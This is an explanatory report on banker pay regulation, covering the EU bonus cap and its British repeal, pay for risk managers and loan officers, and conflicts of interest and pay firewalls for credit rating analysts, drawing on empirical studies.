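Supporters of the cap wanted to make gambles less tempting by limiting what a banker could gain from a successful one. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's *George Osborne doffs his cap to the Advocate General*, the British government replied that talented people might leave Europe, or that banks might raise basic pay instead and be stuck with high costs in bad years.

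Britain asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the cap, partly on the ground that the EU had no legal power to impose it. The EU's treaties leave the level of pay to national governments. In November 2014 Niilo Jääskinen, an advocate general who advises the court, recommended rejecting all of Britain's arguments. According to the European Court of Justice (2014), he reasoned that a fixed ratio of bonus to salary does not limit total pay. Britain withdrew its case later the same day, EurActiv (2014) reported. Banks could still get around the cap by raising fixed pay.

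### Allowances that were fixed in name

HSBC's chief executive, Stuart Gulliver, earned a salary of £1.25m in 2013 and much more in variable pay. On that salary alone, a two-to-one cap would have limited his bonus to £2.5m. HSBC therefore gave him a "fixed pay allowance" of £1.7m a year, with no performance conditions, according to Herald Scotland. If the allowance counted as fixed pay, the cap on his bonus rose to £5.9m. The table also includes his total pay, which Rediff (2015) took from the bank's annual report.

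| Stuart Gulliver's pay, in £m | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Fixed pay allowance, in shares | 0 | 1.7 |
| Minimum pay and benefits | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Total pay | 8.03 | 7.62 |

His total pay fell by 5 per cent, but the share that did not depend on the bank's results rose from about 31 per cent to 55 per cent. Private Banker International reported that HSBC gave similar allowances to 665 senior managers.

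The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, investigated such allowances in 2014 and collected details from 39 institutions. Banks gave the allowances mainly to people whose bonuses would otherwise have broken the cap. The EBA (2014) found that banks usually granted them for a year at a time, left them out of pension calculations and stopped paying them once someone gave notice. Banks counted the allowances as salary when calculating the ratio of bonuses to salary, but could usually cut or cancel future payments at their own discretion, as they could with bonuses.

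Suppose a banker has a salary of €250,000 and a bonus of €750,000, a ratio of three to one. To meet the one-to-one limit without changing the total, the bank relabels €250,000 of the bonus as an allowance. If shareholders approve a two-to-one ratio, it needs to relabel only about €83,000. If the allowance is really variable pay, the ratio is still three to one and the bank is breaking the law.

The EBA's *Opinion on the Use of Allowances* (October 2014) set out when an allowance counts as fixed pay. Its amount and conditions must be set in advance and clear to staff, it must last as long as the person holds the role, the bank must not be able to revoke it, and it must not encourage risk-taking. Any other allowance is variable. The EBA also argued that a discretionary allowance could itself encourage risk-taking, since staff who expected to lose it in a bad year might take risks to avoid one.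 AFME (2014), a lobby group for banks, replied that it could not see where the EBA had found such detailed tests and that the directive offered little guidance.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) gave national supervisors until the end of 2014 to make banks comply with its opinion on allowances. In its 2015 follow-up report, the EBA found that no supervisor had yet adopted new legal rules in response, though several had written to banks or reviewed their pay policies. Of 35 institutions whose pay disclosures the EBA checked, eight had still paid allowances as fixed pay for 2014 after the opinion. Britain, where allowances were most common, promised to apply the EBA's tests from 2015.

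Banks could comply with the EBA's opinion in two ways. One Dutch institution reclassified its allowances as variable pay and still met the cap. Three Irish institutions changed the terms of their allowances, such as whether the bank could revoke them. Banks whose staff were close to the cap had a strong reason to change the terms instead of reclassifying. The opinion therefore closed a loophole partly by leading banks to give up the power to adjust some pay, as Britain had warned.

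### Bonuses and salaries under the cap

De Angelis and colleagues collected banks' pay disclosures from 2011 to 2025. The table gives average variable pay as a percentage of fixed pay.

| | 2011 | Under the cap | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British banks, senior managers | 200% | about 100% or less | 125% | over 140% |
| British banks, other risk takers | 260% | well below 100% | little changed | little changed |
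| EU banks, both groups | well below 100% | well below 100% | little changed | little changed |

The cap constrained pay in Britain but not at the average bank elsewhere in the EU. Even in Britain, the sharp fall in average bonuses in 2014 overstates the cap's effect. The EU widened its definition of material risk takers that year, and the number of them at 13 large banks in Britain rose from 2,600 to 7,800, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP15/22* (2022), the consultation paper that proposed the repeal. If the newly included staff had smaller bonuses, as seems likely, the average would have fallen even without a cap.

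Data that follow individuals provide better evidence. When someone's bonus came close to twice their fixed pay, their fixed pay grew much faster the next year than other people's, mostly through allowances. At banks where bonuses were limited to twice fixed pay, about one in ten risk takers were that close to the limit.

### Executive directors at 45 large banks

Colonnello and colleagues studied executive directors at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. They looked at the largest bonus each contract allowed, which is what the cap restricts. In 2013, 24 executives at nine banks had contracts that allowed bonuses of more than twice their fixed pay, and the average limit among them was more than four times fixed pay. The study compared what happened to these executives and their banks with what happened to executives whose contracts already complied.

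The banks raised these executives' fixed pay and cut their maximum bonuses, leaving expected pay about the same. Suppose an executive has a salary of €1m and a maximum bonus of €4m, and earns half the maximum on average, for expected pay of €3m. A salary of €1.5m and a maximum bonus of €3m meets the two-to-one limit and gives the same expected pay. The lowest possible pay rises from €1m to €1.5m and the highest falls from €5m to €4.5m, so an executive who dislikes risk is better off. The banks did not change the performance targets for bonuses.

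Executives affected by the cap left more often, but the difference was no longer significant once the study excluded chief executives and accounted for changes in leadership. The extra departures were mostly at banks with poor profits, and more experienced or better-paid executives were no more likely to leave. This is evidence against the prediction that the cap would drive out the best people, though the study did not cover traders, who have more employers to choose from.

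The banks most affected by the cap became riskier relative to other banks. The price of insurance against their default rose, as did their beta and the amount of capital they would need in a severe market crash. Their shares also earned less for the risk involved, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Colonnello and colleagues compared banks only with others in the same country and year. The increases in default risk, beta and crash exposure remained in that comparison.

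One explanation is that executives with more guaranteed pay are freer to take risks. The study found some support for this, since the executives' pay did become safer. It found no significant change in the banks' bad loans, funding or share of fixed costs. But only nine banks had affected executives, and these were mostly large international banks that differed from the rest in other ways. The same directive also brought in new capital rules, although one of the study's several checks adjusted for changes in capital. Colonnello and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and do not claim that the cap caused the extra risk.

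### The British repeal

In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced that it would abolish the cap, as part of a budget that unsettled financial markets and helped end her premiership. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority carried the plan through and published their final policy on 24 October 2023. It took effect a week later and covered bonuses for the year already under way.

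The regulators argued that the cap had raised fixed pay, which is hard to cut in a downturn, and had made recruitment harder. They later made the same two arguments about long deferral. They also said they had seen no clear evidence that the cap reduced risk-taking. Only two of the twelve responses to the consultation objected to any part of the plan. One of these two respondents wanted the regulators to pursue the cap's original aims in other ways, such as banning role-based allowances. Banks must still choose an "appropriate" ratio between bonus and fixed pay for each role and keep fixed pay high enough that they could award no bonus at all.

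Barclays raised its bonus limit for senior bankers from two to ten times fixed pay in August 2024. Bonuses grew much less than the limit did. Not all bankers welcomed the change, and one at a European bank said "fixed allowances have been good to us".

### Pay, risk and value after the repeal

The main study of the repeal, by De Angelis and colleagues, first appeared in 2025, and a July 2026 update added a second year of pay data. It compares changes at British banks from 2021 to 2025 with changes at EU banks, which stayed under the cap. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the repeal. The British samples are small, with eight banks for pay and six for share prices.

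After the repeal, pay at British banks rose most for top managers. Relative to EU banks, their variable pay rose by 32 per cent and their fixed pay fell by 15 per cent, so their total pay rose by 19 per cent, or about $2.5m each. Other senior managers' total pay rose by 17 per cent. Below that level, the increase was only about $65,000 a person, and the ratio of variable to fixed pay did not change significantly. For top managers, that ratio rose about twice as much at banks that had relied heavily on bonuses in 2013, so ten years of the cap had not ended those banks' preference for bonuses.

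Neither the price of insurance against British banks' default nor the size of their worst daily share losses changed significantly. Their beta rose by 0.2 to 0.3, or 15 to 22 per cent of the average. They also borrowed more relative to their assets, and their main capital ratio fell after the formal repeal. Share returns did not improve, and return on equity fell by about 2.6 percentage points relative to EU banks.

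The pay results are the most convincing, because the repeal directly changed what banks could offer and pay rose only after it took effect. The rise in beta is harder to attribute to bonuses. It began after the 2022 announcement, in the middle of a British market crisis and a year before any bank could pay a larger bonus. De Angelis and colleagues checked whether the result would hold if the two groups had not moved in parallel, but they allowed for a departure from parallel movement only a tenth as large as the biggest one before the announcement. Two years is also a short time to detect a greater risk of rare disasters.

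One suggested reason shareholders did not gain is that the repeal let banks bid against each other for staff, which raised pay everywhere. This can explain only part of the fall in profitability. The average British bank in the sample had about 47 senior risk takers and 580 others. If each senior risk taker had received the full $2.5m increase and each of the others $65,000, the cost would have been about $155m. In a bank with $30bn of equity, a fall of 2.6 percentage points in return on equity reduces profit by $780m.

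### Whether large bonuses cause excess risk

Beta rose at affected banks after the cap took effect in 2014, as Colonnello and colleagues found, and at British banks after the repeal, as De Angelis and colleagues found. If large bonuses make bankers take more risk, affected banks should have become safer after 2014 and British banks riskier after the repeal. If guaranteed pay encourages risk, the opposite should have happened both times. Each theory fits only one of the increases, so at least one increase probably had another cause.

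These studies are also a poor test of whether smaller bonuses would make banks safer. The cap left executives' expected pay about the same, so it mostly replaced bonuses with fixed pay. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, a cap reduced risk-taking, but no one's salary rose to make up for it. A government could come closer to those conditions by limiting the bonus in euros or by limiting total pay.

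A ratio cap may strengthen the incentive to gamble in some situations. Suppose a trader's bonus rises from zero at a profit of £50m to £2m at a profit of £100m, so that each extra £1m of profit earns £40,000. If the cap halves the maximum bonus, the bank can pay the whole £1m between £50m and £60m, so that each extra £1m of profit in that range earns £100,000. A trader whose profit is just below £50m then has more to gain from a risky position than before. Colonnello and colleagues cite a model by Thanassoulis and Tanaka in which shareholders undo a cap in this way. However, targets did not change in Colonnello and colleagues' data, which suggests that banks did not do this for executives.

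The cap also did not change which decisions earned a bonus, so a loan officer paid by loan volume still earned more by approving a doubtful loan.

### Whether fixed pay makes a bank fragile

The arithmetic behind the regulators' argument about downturns is sound. Suppose a bank has £10bn of revenue, £5bn of costs other than pay and £4bn of pay, leaving a profit of £1bn. Revenue then falls by a quarter and the bank pays no bonuses. If half of the pay was fixed, the bank still makes a profit of £0.5bn. If three-quarters was fixed, it loses £0.5bn.

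The cap could shift a much smaller amount than this. Material risk takers at the average British bank earned about $630m a year in total, according to De Angelis and colleagues. If a one-to-one limit replaced a ratio of 2.5 to one and total pay stayed the same, fixed pay would rise by about $135m a year, which is less than half a per cent of equity at a bank with $30bn of equity. The effect could matter more at banks where pay is large compared with capital. De Angelis and colleagues cite an estimate by Thanassoulis that the pay bill exceeded 80 per cent of the bank's equity in about a tenth of cases. They also cite research by Efing and colleagues that supports the view that bonuses are a way for staff to share a bank's losses.

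The regulators also wanted more pay to be open to malus. Under the current deferral rules, a senior banker earning £1m in total must defer about £268,000 with a two-to-one ratio of variable to fixed pay, and about £413,000 with a ten-to-one ratio. The extra £145,000 deferred matters little unless banks use malus more readily than they have so far.

### The EU's position in late 2026

The cap still applies to EU banks, and removing it would require amending the directive. *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the European Commission planned a wider banking reform by early 2027, and the Commission presented its plans in July 2026. Wilkes (2026) judged in *EU’s plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles* that the package might be too loosely defined to deliver results quickly. The average EU bank also has little to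 gain from repeal, because its bonuses were well below the limit even before the cap existed.

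## Paying the risk managers and loan officers inside banks

Unlike the EU's bonus cap, the rules for control functions address what a bonus rewards. They separate the pay of risk managers, compliance staff and internal auditors from the results of the units they check. Loan officers usually have no such protection, and many earn more when they lend more. Because they also record a rating for each borrower, researchers can see whether pay changes the rating or only the decision to lend.

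### Pay that ignores the business unit

Article 92 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive turns the Financial Stability Board's 2009 call for independent pay into law by requiring banks to pay control staff for meeting their own function's objectives. A bank's remuneration committee must also directly oversee the pay of its most senior risk and compliance officers. British rules repeat the independence requirement almost word for word. The European Banking Authority's guidelines add that control staff's pay should be mostly fixed.

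The guidelines still let the bonuses of control staff depend partly on the results of the whole bank. Suppose a risk manager earns a salary of £150,000 and a bonus of £30,000, and the bank sets its bonus pool as a share of profit. Blocking a deal that would have added 0.1 per cent to profit costs the manager about £30. Blocking a business line that earns a tenth of the profit costs £3,000. The manager probably worries more about angering the head of trading than about losing such small sums.

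Shares link pay to the bank's performance more strongly for senior people. A chief risk officer is normally a material risk taker, so at least half of the officer's bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. Since October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority has let banks pay more of the up-front part in cash if they put correspondingly more shares into the deferred part, and it considers this shift towards deferred shares good practice. Suppose a British chief risk officer receives a £400,000 bonus every year, and the bank pays the deferred £160,000 entirely in shares that vest in equal yearly instalments over four years. Just after each award, the officer has £400,000 of unvested shares. If the officer then reported a hidden loss and the share price fell by a quarter as a result, it would cost the officer £100,000.

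### The standing of the chief risk officer

A chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's may indicate how much authority the officer has. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, included this ratio in an index of the strength of risk management at large US banks. The index also reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five highest-paid executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme share losses during it. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher index in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

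A cautious board might both appoint a powerful chief risk officer and stay out of subprime mortgages, so the appointment itself may not have prevented any losses. Measuring the index a year earlier does not solve this, because a cautious board tends to stay cautious. The bias could also run the other way if banks that plan to take more risk hire stronger risk managers to handle it. Because pay is only one part of the index, the study does not show that a raise for the chief risk officer would make a bank safer.

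The evidence that risk managers' authority matters is cleaner. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval only for loans above a certain level of measured risk. Berg compared loans on either side of this threshold and also used a change in the threshold. Involving a risk manager cut default rates by more than half.

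Requiring a second person's approval can also make the first judgement less honest. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that loan officers proposed inflated ratings for small businesses when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected this and reversed part of the inflation.

### An experiment with Indian loan officers

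In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers assessed real applications for small-business loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. In each session they reviewed six files: four loans that borrowers had repaid, one that had defaulted and one application that the original lender had refused. The researchers chose the pay scheme at random.

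| Pay scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaults | Refused | Approving pays if the chance of default is below | Share of files approved | Share of bad loans refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees | 50% | 72% | 28% |
| Penalty for default | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 | 33% | 69% | 39% |
| Volume bonus | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 | 100% | 84% | 19% |

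The break-even points follow from the payments. Under the penalty scheme, approving a loan with a chance of default d earns on average

50(1 − d) − 100d = 50 − 150d,

which is positive only if d is below a third. Under the volume bonus an officer always earned more by approving, yet officers still refused 16 per cent of the files. Cole and colleagues think concern for reputation is one reason. The penalty scheme raised the lender's profit by about $150 to $175 per approved loan, or roughly 3 per cent of the median loan.

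Officers also scored each applicant from 0 to 100, but nobody reviewed these ratings and they had no effect on pay. Cole and colleagues conclude that volume pay distorts how officers perceive risk, but their evidence is weak. Without adjustment, officers on the volume bonus gave ratings 0.145 standard deviations higher than officers on the weak incentive. Adjusting for which officer had rated which loan reduced the gap to 0.006, with a margin of error that rules out an increase of more than about 1.5 points out of 100. So the volume bonus clearly changed which loans officers approved but had little or no effect on how risky they said the loans were.

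The researchers delayed some payments by three months. In sessions where officers had to pay for extra information about an applicant, the penalty scheme led them to buy significantly more of it than the weak incentive did, but this increase disappeared when payment was delayed. The delay may also have made the volume bonus less harmful, since the loans that officers approved were more profitable, but this difference was only marginally significant.

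Because the loans' outcomes were already known, this test captures the drawback of delay that Hoffmann and colleagues describe but not the benefit of new evidence. The result shows that even a short wait can weaken a good incentive, which a bank would have to weigh against what it learns by waiting.

In other sessions, the penalty scheme imitated a clawback by starting officers with 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. These officers bought somewhat more information and approved slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant.

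### Re-entering the data until the loan passes

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines a large European bank where customer ratings, unlike those in the experiment, had consequences. A computer rated each customer from 1 (best) to 24 using facts such as income, debts and payment history, and rejected any application that missed the pass mark. Loan officers could not overrule a rejection, but they entered the data themselves and could change it and try again. They could earn a fee only if the customer's rating was good enough, and their bonus, worth up to 25 per cent of salary, depended on lending and not on defaults.

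The records cover 242,011 applications for consumer loans between May 2008 and June 2010. In May 2009, one customer with debts of €23,000 applied for €4,000. The application was rated 12, one notch worse than the 11 needed to pass. The loan officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and lowered the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan.

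The pass mark can be used to test whether such changes were honest corrections. On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened the mark from 14 to 11 without lowering officers' sales targets. Officers then made on average 0.83 more attempts on applications that first scored 12, which would previously have passed. They made fewer attempts on most of those that scored 15 or worse, which were now further from passing.

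Repeated attempts at rating a loan also predicted default. Among loans that finished exactly on the old pass mark, 7.1 per cent defaulted within a year if the officer had made one or two attempts, and 12.2 per cent if the officer had made more. On the new pass mark the figures were 7.8 and 10.1 per cent. The customer's first rating predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last attempts did not. Officers made more attempts after months in which they had closed few loans.

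Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate in the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that the loan officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Taking judgement away from loan officers did not make the ratings reliable, because they still controlled the inputs.

### Ratings that stopped predicting default

Berg and colleagues could see the inflation because one computer system recorded every attempt. Pay can also make ratings worse without changing their average. In 2005 a large US bank changed the pay of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) analysed more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005 in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*.

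The bank cut these officers' salaries by a fifth and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the value of loans made, a quarter on their number and a quarter on the speed of decisions. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers later found that more than 5 per cent of their approvals were unsatisfactory. Officers moved to the new pay plan or stayed on the old one depending on which of two old personnel systems held their records. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had dealt with similar applications in 2004 and made similar decisions.

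The bonus was meant to bring in new customers, but the number and quality of applications did not change. Officers approved 31 per cent more loans, and the loans were 15 per cent larger. In the bonus group, about 17 per cent of approved loans exceeded the amount the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5 per cent elsewhere. The default rate rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 4.3 per cent. The bank's risk-management division, which checked the results monthly, recommended ending the programme, and the bank went back to fixed salaries in 2006.

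Officers rated each applicant from 1 (safest) to 10. The average rating of approved applicants did not change, so a manager who looked only at averages would have seen nothing wrong. But the ratings no longer predicted which loans would default, whereas ratings by officers on fixed salaries did. The ratings also had about a third of their usual weight in approval decisions. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers overlooked bad signs that did not appear in credit scores or accounts. Officers may have ignored what they knew, or spent less time finding out, since faster decisions earned them more.

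### Rotation and the reporting of bad news

Loan officers can also have career reasons to hide risk, which changing the bonus formula would not remove. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina where each officer recommended loans to a firm and rated it every month from 1 (safest) to 5. Downgrading a firm suggested that the officer had made a poor loan. The bank's policy was to move each firm to a different officer after about three years.

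Their model shows why a successor matters. Suppose skilled officers make sound loans 80 per cent of the time and spot 75 per cent of the loans that go bad, while for unskilled officers the figures are 20 and 25 per cent. The bank initially puts the chance that an officer is skilled at 50 per cent. Reporting a bad loan lowers this to 43 per cent, because making the loan counts against the officer slightly more than spotting the problem counts in their favour. If nobody else will look at the loan, staying silent keeps the estimate at 50 per cent.

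Now suppose a successor will take over and has an even chance of spotting the problem, and the bank expects officers to report what they find. The estimate for an officer who stays silent falls to 8 per cent if the successor finds the problem and rises to 62 per cent if not. The average is 35 per cent, so the officer does better by reporting the loan.

The bank's data fit this account. After controlling for other banks' ratings of the same firms, firms rated 2 at the end of an officer's second year with them were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, when a change of officer was imminent, the gap in default likelihood was 28 percentage points. Ratings also became better predictors of default when the officer stayed, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. Ratings that a computer produced without the officer's input did not improve in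 this way.

Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15 per cent fewer firms. The reduction was two to four times greater if a successor exposed the problem, while new officers were not penalised for downgrades in their first six months. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were already established, did not change their ratings as rotation approached. Hertzberg and colleagues studied a single bank, but the timing of the change is hard to explain without rotation. The bank obtained franker ratings without changing anyone's pay terms.

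A new officer has to get to know the borrower again, however, and may not be able to verify what the last one learned. *Costs of Job Rotation* argues that when information about a borrower is hard to verify, the bank can't tell which officer is to blame for a bad loan, so both have less reason to work hard. Evidence from China also suggests that clear responsibility and long working relationships help. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that ratings predicted loan outcomes better after Chinese banks gave authority to individual loan officers in 2002 and 2003. Ratings were also more informative when the officer had worked longer with the branch president who approved the loan, and frequent rotation would cut such partnerships short.

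## Pay firewalls for credit rating analysts

A credit rating agency has less reason than a bank to stop its staff from inflating ratings, because it has no loans of its own to lose money on and the borrowers it rates pay its fees. Since the financial crisis, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have tried to keep those fees from influencing individual analysts.

### How the issuer's money reaches the analyst

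A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, with AAA as the safest grade. Investors accept less interest on a highly rated bond, so borrowers want high ratings. Until 1970 investors paid the agencies by subscription. According to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the agencies then switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the borrower issuing the bond pays for the rating. An issuer that dislikes its rating can take its next bond to a rival agency. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) summarises the critics' case that only the fear of penalties or a ruined reputation keeps the agencies from inflating ratings, and that this fear may be too weak.

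A rating agency's dependence on issuers affects its analysts partly through their pay. Suppose an agency earns $4bn a year from ratings, $4m of it from one issuer. An analyst has a $40,000 bonus and $200,000 of the agency's shares, both of which rise and fall in proportion to the agency's revenue. If a harsh rating drives the issuer away, the analyst loses $40 of bonus and $200 on the shares. If a stricter method for rating a whole class of bonds drives away a tenth of the agency's revenue, the analyst loses $4,000 of bonus and $20,000 on the shares. Such pay gives the analyst little reason to inflate a single rating but a strong reason to resist a stricter method.

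Analysts face two other pressures on individual ratings. Managers with market-share targets notice each lost deal. In 2007 Moody's managers were asked by email whether it was a cause for concern that the agency's share of one type of deal had slipped to 94 per cent, from more than 98 per cent in earlier quarters. The issuer may also be a future employer. If a job there pays $100,000 a year more, a rating that raises the analyst's chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth $1,000 in the first year alone, about four times what the analyst would lose in pay if the issuer left.

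### Ratings above the agency's own model

Before the crisis, agencies earned large fees for rating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts, then often mortgage bonds, and divides the income from them into slices called tranches. The AAA tranche has first claim on this income, so its investors accept the lowest interest. The bank that assembles the CDO therefore wants that tranche to be as large as possible. If the agency lets the bank move $50m from a tranche that pays 7 per cent to one that pays 5 per cent, the interest bill falls by $1m a year.

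The agencies used statistical models to work out how large the AAA tranche could safely be, but analysts could depart from the result. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the actual AAA tranches of 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency with the sizes its model implied. In an earlier version of the paper, the actual tranches were 12.1 per cent larger on average. Adjustments tended to be larger when the model allowed a smaller AAA tranche.

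CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, and Griffin and Tang found the model's direct output more accurate than the ratings the agency assigned. An analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model, such as knowing that a particular manager picks sound assets, but if the adjustments had reflected such knowledge, the adjusted CDOs should have held up as well as the others. The pattern suggests that analysts were making adjustments to reach the size of AAA tranche that banks expected. We can't tell from this whether they did so for their bonuses, on their managers' instructions or because they believed the deals were safe.

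Competition between agencies seems to have made the problem worse. In rating shopping, an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most favourable rating, even if each agency gives its honest opinion. In rating catering, an agency loosens its own opinion to match a rival's. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* tested both explanations on CDOs rated by Moody's, S&P or both. AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Shopping alone would predict the opposite, because the agency that didn't rate a CDO had presumably refused to give it a AAA. The agencies also adjusted their ratings upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient, as catering would predict.

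### Moody's as a listed company

Moody's became a separately listed company in 2000, after its parent, Dun & Bradstreet, split in two. Its managers then had their own share price to support, and members of Congress later alleged that Moody's had loosened its standards to win market share. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) tested the allegation in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* by comparing Moody's ratings before and after the listing with those of S&P, which belonged to a listed publisher throughout.

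After 2000, Moody's ratings became significantly more favourable to issuers relative to S&P's, for both corporate bonds and structured products such as CDOs. The difference was larger for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. There was little evidence that Moody's higher ratings predicted default any better, as they would have if it had simply become better at spotting sound borrowers.

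A later paper by Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's was also relatively generous to companies in which its own large shareholders had invested. The effect was stronger for larger and longer-held investments. This can happen even when no analyst has a personal stake, as long as the managers know who owns the agency.

Kedia and colleagues compared agencies, not analysts' contracts, so they can't separate the effect of employees owning shares from the effect of investors demanding growth. Either effect would be hard to remove with rules about individual analysts.

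### What S&P and Moody's admitted

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued S&P over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs, and S&P settled for $1.375bn in February 2015. It admitted no breach of the law but agreed to a statement of facts. S&P had told investors that business relationships did not affect its ratings, but its executives had considered the effect on business with issuers in deciding when to test and introduce updates to the CDO model. Eric Holder, the attorney general, said S&P's leaders had more than once ignored senior analysts who warned that top-rated products were performing badly.

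Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864m, also without admitting a breach of the law. It acknowledged that it had rated some structured securities AAA using a more lenient standard than its published one. It agreed to keep its commercial and rating work separate, and its chief executive had to certify for at least five years that it was doing so.

S&P's admission is the more useful evidence of how revenue influences ratings. It concerns executives who controlled the model, so a ban on tying analysts' pay to fees would not have prevented the delay in updating it. An analyst with a fixed salary and no shares who honestly applied the outdated model would still have produced inflated ratings.

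### Analysts who leave to join companies they rated

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, using other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but the study found no evidence that they inflated their ratings of other companies.

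These analysts were probably not optimists in general, because their other ratings were normal. An analyst who sincerely admires a company might both rate it highly and want to work there, so some inflated ratings may not have been deliberate favours. Whatever the motive, the inflated ratings became less informative when measured against market indicators of the companies' credit quality.

Analysts can also improve their job prospects by being accurate. A bank that wants to build sound CDOs, or to understand how agencies think, has a reason to hire the best analysts. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, linked the careers of analysts who rated structured products to how their ratings later performed, and found that investment banks more often hired the more accurate analysts. Her 2019 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also titled *The Job Rating Game*, contrasts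 this incentive with former congressman Barney Frank's view that nobody is tough on a company they hope will hire them.

On average, the analysts in Kempf's study who moved to a bank had rated that bank's securities no differently from others. But their accuracy on those securities fell in their last year at Moody's, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school. Both studies therefore found problems shortly before the move. A ban on all such moves would remove the temptation to favor a future employer, but also a reward for years of accurate work. Reviewing the analyst's final ratings would preserve that reward while checking for bias in the period when the studies found it.

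### The firewall, rule by rule

Section 932 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened US law on credit rating agencies registered with the SEC, of which there were ten at the end of 2024. In 2014 the SEC added detailed rules to the conflict-of-interest rules it had made in 2007. The main EU law is the Credit Rating Agencies Regulation of 2009. The table compares the main US and EU provisions.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
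|---|---|---|
| Fees | Nobody who determines ratings may negotiate the fee | Analysts may not take part in fee negotiations |
| Sales | Nobody who sells ratings, or lets sales considerations influence them, may help to determine one | Covered by the rules on fees and pay |
| Analysts' pay | No specific limit | Pay and appraisal may not depend on the agency's revenue from the companies it rates |
| Shares in rated companies | An agency may not issue a rating if an analyst who helped to determine it directly owns the issuer's securities | Analysts may not trade the securities of companies in their own area |
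| Job with a rated company | The agency reviews the analyst's ratings from the previous year and reports the move to the SEC | The agency reviews two years of work, and the analyst must wait six months after a rating before taking a key management post |
| Dependence on one client | No rating for a client that provided 10 per cent or more of last year's revenue | The agency must name clients that provide more than 5 per cent |

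The rule separating ratings from sales is the closest American equivalent to a pay firewall. An agency would probably break it by paying an analyst a share of an issuer's fees, because sales considerations would then influence the rating. Dodd-Frank explicitly restricts pay only for some of the people who oversee the analysts. An agency may not link its compliance officer's pay to its financial performance, or its independent directors' pay to its business results.

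The EU rule directly covers analysts and the people who approve their ratings. In the earlier example, it would prevent the agency from tying the $40,000 bonus to fees from issuers. Neither the EU regulation nor the American conflict rules have a specific provision on shares in the agency or its parent company, so the analyst could keep the $200,000 holding that produced most of the loss in the example.

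When an analyst joins a company they helped rate, the American look-back rule requires the agency to check whether the conflict influenced the rating and to correct the rating if it did. By then investors may have bought the company's bonds. The review also depends on the agency finding fault with its own work, which is easier when it can compare its rating with those of other agencies, but many bonds have only one rating.

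Another rule covers the adjustments that Griffin and Tang studied. When an agency relies substantially on a model to rate an asset-backed security, it must record the reason for any material difference between the model's output and the rating. Analysts can still depart from the model's output, but examiners can read their reasons afterwards.

### What examiners have found

SEC staff examine every registered rating agency each year. By law they may not regulate the substance of a rating or the method behind it, so they check whether the agency followed its own procedures and the conflict-of-interest rules. The SEC's annual staff report (2025) covers examinations that ended in September 2024.

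At one of the three largest agencies (S&P, Moody's and Fitch), several analysts had kept securities that the agency's policy required them to sell. One of them had voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. The agency itself reported the case to the SEC, held a new vote and dismissed the analyst. At a small agency, a senior sales employee told an analyst that numerous ratings needed changing, and the agency then called an unscheduled rating committee meeting to act on them. Two other agencies had failed to record why an asset-backed rating differed from their model's result.

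The previous year's examinations had found a different kind of breach. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *U.S. SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report* (2024), the chair of a rating committee at a large agency had pressed for higher ratings for business reasons. Separating analysts from sales staff can't stop an analyst who already knows which clients matter to the business from favoring them.

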